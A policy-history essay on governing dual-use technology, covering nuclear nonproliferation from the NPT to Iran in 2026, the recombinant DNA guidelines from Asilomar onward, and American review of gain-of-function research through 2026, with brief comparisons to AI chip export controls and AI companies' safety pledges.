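Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and required much less of governments than the Baruch Plan, since they could keep their own nuclear plants. It is usually described as a bargain in which states that forgo the bomb and accept safeguards get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. By the end of 1970, 57 states had joined, and 191 are parties today, according to Knox and Squassoni.

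A weakness of the treaty is that it allows enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, so a member can legally get within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy described how Iran's enrichment plans split the members between those who wanted limits on the technology itself and those who wanted limits only on "states of concern". The first approach would affect countries with civil fuel-cycle programmes, such as Japan and Brazil, while the second requires agreement on which states to distrust. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep what it has learned.

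According to Vermeer, the American Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953, which promoted civil nuclear technology abroad, probably accelerated proliferation, although it also produced important parts of the present control system. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, such as reactors, enrichment equipment and specialised materials, and on conditions of sale. The buyer must normally accept safeguards and promise not to use the goods for explosives. Each government then applies the rules through its own export licences, the method the United States now uses for AI chips. The group has no inspectors and cannot punish a member. Its rules also do little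 to stop sales by suppliers outside the group or sales of unlisted goods.

Even a leading member of the nonproliferation regime can neglect the purpose of the rules at home. A chapter in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes how, in 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant that would have enriched uranium with lasers, a technique that could appeal to a country seeking nuclear weapons. The commission regarded the proliferation risk as mostly the executive branch's responsibility, and the executive branch ignored it. Of the parties with detailed knowledge of the process, only GE Hitachi, the company applying for the licence, tried to assess the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

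### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let them go anywhere.

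Export controls also missed much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraq's main method was to separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. Few people were looking for this because the United States had abandoned the method as inefficient after using it in the Manhattan Project, and much of the equipment was ordinary industrial machinery. Iraq also bought centrifuge parts and advice from European companies and engineers. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second control list, covering industrial goods with nuclear uses, and agreed to require most buyers to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol.

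The new export rules were still designed for sales by companies in the member countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in the European centrifuge programme, and took designs and supplier names home. After helping Pakistan enrich uranium for its bomb, he sold the technology abroad. According to Wood and colleagues, the centrifuge spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's middlemen had parts made in several countries, including Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

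In October 2003 the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* records that Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and accepted unconditional inspections, and that its centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state, whether or not it belonged to a suppliers' group, to control exports of such goods and to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Libya bought equipment for years without getting a working enrichment plant, which suggests that parts and drawings were of limited use to a country without a capable engineering organisation.

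Controls failed differently in North Korea, where the accounting worked. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

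A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but broke down in 2002 after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors had given about thirteen years' warning before the test. Other governments used the time to negotiate and impose sanctions. They also considered military action, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. After this failure, it was hard to argue that early detection alone would deter a determined government.

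### Kemp's argument and the replies

Iraq and Khan both depended on foreign suppliers, so better export controls might have stopped them. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that such controls can work for much longer. Kemp argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-style gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold.

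A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move outwards and the gas nearer the centre contains a little more uranium-235. One machine achieves only a small change, so engineers connect many in sequence. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used another method, gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. A passage from Kemp's article, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), compares the two:

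| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1940s | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 12,000 at its wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | Would fit in a school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's electricity use | One diesel generator |

A small plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and in 2014 might have cost as little as $20 million. It would be hard to find because it would need little space, power or staff. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American policymakers became aware of this danger in 1959 and 1960.

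Kemp's main evidence is a historical study of about twenty national centrifuge programmes. Kemp and colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, while LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the figure as 13 of 20. Kemp also cites formerly secret American and British studies that support this conclusion. The bomb's technical requirements have stayed the same while the abilities of ordinary states have grown. Kemp therefore thinks policy should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and the prestige the bomb brings.

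The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, reviewing Kemp's article for LobeLog, accepts that controls have been porous and will remain so. He takes this as a reason to rely on them less, though it does not make them worthless. Kemp concedes that states need to know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

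The history of the Khan network suggests another reply. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all obtained centrifuge designs or equipment from abroad, which is surprising if a determined government can easily build a basic centrifuge itself. Kemp could answer that buying was merely quicker, but then supplier controls still delay a government, and purchases can be traced, as Libya's were. The programmes that succeeded without help also include those of rich industrial countries such as Sweden and Italy, which are weak evidence of what a poor or isolated state could do.

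Kemp's argument is about states and applies much less to terrorists. A small group would find it very difficult to hide and run even a cafeteria-sized enrichment plant for a year, so its easiest route to a bomb would be to steal or buy fissile material. Selden, of the Livermore experiment, later said that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Guarding existing material is still the most important control against terrorist groups, though it does less to restrain a state that can make its own.

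### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. Over twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

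In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said a deal with Iran would let inspectors return. By mid-November they had not visited any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency told its members it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

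In September 2026, the IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% still dated from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That stock makes the unvisited plant at Isfahan more important. Reaching 60% takes about 99% of the separation work needed to get from natural uranium to 90%, the level usually associated with weapons, so even a small plant could do the remaining enrichment if Iran still has the material and working centrifuges. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but it also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had and where.

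Each side blames the other for this. At the IAEA's board in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi has said Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran remains bound by its safeguards agreement. But other governments may notice that two nuclear-armed states bombed plants that were under safeguards, and may worry that telling inspectors where their nuclear material is also reveals its location to an attacker.

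The same dispute helped to cause the failure of the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the eight-page text forward for adoption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament, which is their side of the treaty's bargain.

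It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The legal effect is small, because the treaty and the safeguards agreements stay in force without a final document, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. The political damage could be larger, since most states able to build a bomb have chosen not to.

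## Recombinant DNA and the rules scientists wrote for themselves

The biologists doing genetic engineering wrote the first rules for it. They sorted experiments by how dangerous each might be and set laboratory precautions to match. They worried mainly about accidents, and their rules did little about deliberate misuse.

### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was learning to join DNA from different sources, including SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in newborn laboratory mammals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that laboratory workers would be at risk if tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the new molecules into bacteria, but he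 could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off.

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* using a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

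The committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

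The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause they requested would delay worthwhile research. They included Cohen and Boyer, who had a good deal to lose from the pause.

The National Library of Medicine says that scientists observed the moratorium universally, and Berg said the same in a later account that Vermeer quotes. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation is known. But compliance was likely. Few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit for the results only by publishing them, which would reveal the violation. The pause was also short, since the meeting to reconsider it was only seven months away.

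### The Asilomar meeting

The scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Vermeer puts the number of participants at about 140. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four attorneys. Five of the scientists came from the Soviet Union.

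Most participants agreed that research should resume if laboratories could contain the organisms. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Because they expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", they advised starting with strict precautions and changing them as evidence came in.

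Their most original idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive or spread outside a laboratory. The participants thought this could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", provided that researchers tested the weakened organisms and did not just assume they were weak. Some experiments still seemed too dangerous to do at all, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or copying the genes for toxins. (Experiments that make existing pathogens more dangerous later got a review system of their own.)

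### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH's advisory committee first met immediately after Asilomar and spent most of the year turning the recommendations into detailed rules. Many people wrote to criticize a July 1975 draft, most because they thought it was too lax. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, heard comments at a public meeting in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

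Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how the system worked. Permitted experiments with *E. coli* had two ratings, one for physical containment (P) and one for biological containment (EK, after the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12):

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as limiting airborne droplets |
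| P3 | Laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows in |
| P4 | Isolated laboratory with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

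The guidelines always required both physical and biological containment, in case one failed. A spilled millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so about ten might survive even if the strain was EK2. Physical containment made the spill less likely to leave the room.

The ratings depended mostly on where the foreign DNA came from. Primate DNA had the strictest rating because primate tissue may contain viruses that can infect people. It required P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, and since NIH had not certified any EK3 system by January 1977, only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* in nature required only P1 and EK1, because the experiment was unlikely to produce a combination that had never occurred naturally. The guidelines prohibited some work altogether, including releasing any recombinant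 organism into the environment.

### One experiment under the guidelines

A biologist who wanted to find and copy a particular chicken gene in 1977 would usually run a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all of the bird's DNA, putting the fragments into bacteria, and searching for the bacteria that had received the right one. Since nobody knew what the other fragments might do, shotgun experiments with bird DNA required P3 and EK2 containment. To meet the EK2 requirement, the biologist could use χ1776, a weakened strain that NIH had certified for use with either of two plasmids.

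In the grant application, the biologist had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment. The university's biohazard committee examined the laboratory and certified that it met the P3 standard. At NIH, the panel of scientists who judged the application's merit also checked the hazard estimate. If the panel and the biologist could not agree, the question could go to the national advisory committee. Once the work began, the biologist had to train the staff, plan for emergencies, and report any accident or serious illness.

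After isolating the bacteria with the chicken gene and showing that they carried no harmful genes, the biologist could move the work down to P2 and EK1. A biologist who purified the fragment to 99% before putting it into bacteria, and had evidence that it was harmless, could start one step lower, at either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

The precautions were therefore strictest when the biologist knew least about the DNA. However, the person who wanted to do the experiment made the first estimate of the danger. The local committee was a weak check on that estimate because its main job in 1976 was to certify buildings and equipment. Approving individual experiments became a central task only later.

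### Funding as the means of enforcement

The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. The original version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH still had a great deal of power, because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Department of Defense and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees.

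Private companies were outside this system. Singer expected many of them to comply voluntarily, but NIH had no grant to withdraw from a company that broke its promise. The safety pledges AI companies make today have a similar weakness. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended legislation to cover private companies. Members of Congress proposed several bills, but none passed.

### The relaxation from 1978

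NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and loosened them further over the next few years. The original guidelines called for a review at least once a year, so revision was part of the design. In its 1976 impact statement, NIH had called the hazards speculative, said that no one was known to have created a dangerous organism with the technique, and conceded that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

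Foreign DNA is usually a burden to a bacterium, which was one reason to expect little danger. NIH calculated that a new organism that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural competitor would fall to one in a million after about 200 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. NIH acknowledged that genes for antibiotic resistance are an exception, because they help a bacterium wherever people use the antibiotic. The argument therefore supported relaxing the rules on most experiments, but not on those that add such genes, one of the two kinds that Berg's committee had singled out.

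Better evidence came from outside molecular biology. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting DNA into the K-12 strain of *E. coli* would not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then exposed mice to *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the end of the decade many laboratories had used recombinant DNA techniques without known harm.

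These results justified weaker precautions for ordinary experiments. They also mean that the guidelines were never tested against the kind of danger they were written for. The absence of accidents could mean that containment worked or that most of the organisms were harmless.

### What Asilomar left out

The participants at Asilomar discussed how to do the experiments safely, but not how people might eventually use the results. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected in 1975 that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the work as a possible prelude to engineering plants, animals and ultimately people (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

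Biological weapons were the most serious omission for security. A P4 laboratory can keep an organism from escaping by accident, but it does not protect against a scientist or government that intends to release one. Still, the narrow agenda helped the participants agree on airlocks and weakened bacteria in four days, which would have been very unlikely if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings.

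The public had little part in the meeting. Journalists could report on it, but people who lived near the laboratories had no say. Singer lists 14 members of the advisory committee that wrote the guidelines, as of July 1976. Only Emmette Redford, of a school of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. David Hogness, who led the first drafting group, had signed the 1974 letter and worked on recombinant DNA himself.

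### The dispute in Cambridge

On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Issues in Science and Technology quotes him as saying that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". The city set up a review board of residents, and the research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules the city council would accept.

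The board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Scientists explained their experiments to the members, who also heard public debates between supporters of competing safety rules. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than NIH by requiring a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. It applied to work in the city regardless of who funded it, which filled the gap in NIH's authority over private companies. At least six other American cities, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, drew up their own rules.

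Congress passed none of the 1970s proposals to regulate recombinant DNA research, but Cambridge did pass an ordinance. The National Library of Medicine's history overlooks it, saying that no federal, state or local proposal became law and that scientists regulated themselves instead. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that self-policing was only a small part of a much longer negotiation with the public. It adds that the ordinance did not drive the research away, since Cambridge became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

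Critics of Asilomar argue that by acting first, biologists pre-empted legislation and kept control of the rules. They are partly right, because when Congress took up the subject, NIH already had a working system, and members could reasonably doubt that they needed another. But a law passed in 1977 would probably have fixed in place precautions that soon looked excessive, whereas NIH could revise its guidelines every year. The biologists also called attention to a hazard that few outsiders had noticed, before anyone was hurt. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can recognise a risk early and design sensible precautions, but weaker evidence that they can govern themselves, because NIH enforced the rules and Cambridge had to add the inspections.

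### The gene-edited babies of 2018

A later attempt to hold back an experiment by agreement failed. By 2013 biologists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing DNA much more precisely than before. Scientists could now alter human embryos, making changes that would last for life and pass to descendants. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on this work until there was agreement on how to do it safely and ethically.

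In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. This violated the regulations of China's health and science ministries, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may deter other scientists, but it came after the children were born. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

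Several differences may explain why the norm held in 1974 but failed in 2018. By 2018 far more laboratories could do the forbidden experiment, and NIH's control over American grants could not enforce the norm in China. Biologists had also been able to settle many of their arguments about *E. coli* by testing it, whereas no experiment can show whether parents should be allowed to choose their children's genes. When some scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists replied that it was unnecessary and unhelpful. Reports from the American national academies and the World Health Organization then recommended conditions for future trials rather than a strict moratorium.

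The norm may have restrained others despite this one violation. But a single birth was enough to break it, and the norm gave colleagues who knew about the plan no clear duty to report it.

### The anniversary and the new NIH policy

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for a summit on the future of biotechnology, according to a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter. The organisers responded to some of the old criticism by bringing in a wider range of people and broadening the agenda. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* describes a mix of researchers, policymakers, industry experts and artists. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists synthetic cells, the combination of AI with biotechnology, and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory as topics.

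Participants in this larger and more varied meeting found it harder to agree, and they produced a collection of "entreaties" instead of a single statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that at least 10% of attendees endorsed each one, so an entreaty could appear without majority support. In an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), civil society groups and academics outside the meeting disputed the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it produced.

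NIH's own revision has more force because money is attached to it. In March 2025 NIH told institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025), and in September it began a general overhaul of its biosafety rules (NIH, 2025). In August 2026 it issued a draft policy to replace the guidelines that date from 1976 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

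The draft would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but not modified plants. Including natural pathogens makes sense, since a natural virus can be more dangerous than most recombinant bacteria. NIH (2026) also proposes less paperwork for low-risk research. One committee member could approve some experiments on behalf of the whole committee, which is not possible now. Committees could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous organisms without NIH's approval, but would need it the first time they did so for the most dangerous groups.

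In return, institutions would have to publish their reports of accidents, including minor ones, and keep them public for at least five years. Each committee would need at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. A new national centre would collect data on accidents and near misses. Future decisions about containment could then have a firmer basis than the scientists' judgement that NIH had to rely on in 1976.

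Enforcement would still depend on funding. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research, whoever pays for it, or risk losing its funding. NIH only encourages others to follow the policy, so a company without NIH money would be as free to decline as companies were in 1976. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

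## Review of gain-of-function research

The laboratory containment that NIH required in 1976 does not prevent people from misusing published results. If an experiment shows which changes would make a virus spread more easily, a reader of the paper could try to make the same changes elsewhere. American officials first tried to review such work when scientists were about to publish it, and later moved the review to when scientists apply for funding.

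### The seven experiments in the Fink report

The National Research Council's 2004 report on dual-use research is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before anyone carries them out or publishes them. These are experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
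3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. help someone turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon

Unlike the NIH ratings, the Fink list depends on what the experiment will produce, which a scientist may not know at the start. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, describes the resulting worry that terrorists might modify smallpox in a similar way.

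The committee also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board can advise on research but has no legal power to stop it or block a paper's publication.

### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese argued that these figures made the virus look deadlier than it was, because people with mild infections rarely go to a hospital. The virus did not spread readily from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so.

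In 2011 two NIH-funded groups made versions of H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

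The government asked NSABB for advice, and in late 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. At first, it was less worried about accidents at other laboratories repeating the work. In January 2012 the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, and they eventually extended the pause to a year.

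The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers. This time, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NIH explained that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information (*NIH Statement*, 2012, reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy). One clarification was that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

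Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports another reason for the reversal. Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health, since viruses already circulating needed very few mutations to spread between ferrets. That made publication more useful, because people who monitor bird flu would know what to look for, but also riskier, because someone trying to make a dangerous virus would want to know the same thing.

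### Whether to withhold results

The case for withholding details is that a journal can publish them later if the danger turns out to be small, but cannot take them back. Most readers also do not need the full method. A health official can act on the news that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air, and the few specialists who need the exact mutations could get them privately.

Private sharing was the weak part of this plan. The board did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them, but no system existed for deciding who those people were in every country where the virus infected poultry. Other scientists could also have found the same mutations themselves. The board's March statement favoured free communication unless the research posed significant and immediate risks, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, an article from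 CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota.

Withholding the method also comes too late to prevent much of the danger. By the time a journal receives the paper, the virus is already stored in a laboratory and the researchers know how to make it. Leaving out the method might have delayed someone who wanted to misuse the research, but it would not have made a laboratory accident less likely.

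The next rules therefore applied before an experiment began. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a 2013 framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, for proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Officials could fund a project only if it met seven conditions. One was that the researchers expected to share the results widely, which in effect ruled out funding for experiments whose results were likely to be too dangerous to publish.

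Another condition was that the virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If nature is very unlikely to produce a virus, studying it does little to prepare for an outbreak, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of one.

### American rules since 2014

All the later American rules work mainly through federal funding, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did:

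| Rule | Who decides, and when | Work covered | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | The White House, until it had a new policy | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals | Other pathogens, private funding, urgent work with a waiver |
| HHS framework, 2017 | An HHS group advises the funding agency before it awards a grant | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people | Natural pathogens, surveillance, vaccine development, private funding |
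| Federal policy, May 2024 | Institutions and funding agencies, with higher review of the riskiest proposals before funding | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Private funding |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Funding agencies, for both new and current projects | Research that makes a disease agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, with potentially serious consequences for society | Private funding |
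| Federal policy, July 2026 | A single federal board advises the agency before it awards a grant | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences | Institutions without federal funding, purely computational design |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, where staff shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even leading laboratories make basic mistakes. The Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were hard to assess because discoveries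 are often unexpected. NIH identified 21 projects with experiments that fell under the pause, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

The pause ended when HHS adopted the 2017 framework. The funding agency first decided whether a proposed project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a review group with members from several disciplines. The group considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation, whereas a negative decision under the 2013 framework had blocked the funding.

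The group reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the reviews. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and NIH resumed funding them in 2019 with changes to reduce the risk. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their pathogen-enhancing parts unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the project referred in 2019 but none of the one referred in 2024.

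The total of four projects in about seven years could mean that very little research of this kind exists or that agencies referred too little of it. GAO could not rule out under-referral. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". The review group saw only the projects that agencies chose to send, and every referral up to September 2022 had come from a single NIH institute. HHS also did not disclose who was in the group, partly because staff had received threats.

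The 2024 policy combined the framework with earlier rules on dual-use research and covered many more agents. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus but complained that the public would still learn little about the projects under review, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Epstein's more serious objection is that the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so officials could approve creating a pathogen that would probably never have caused a pandemic otherwise.

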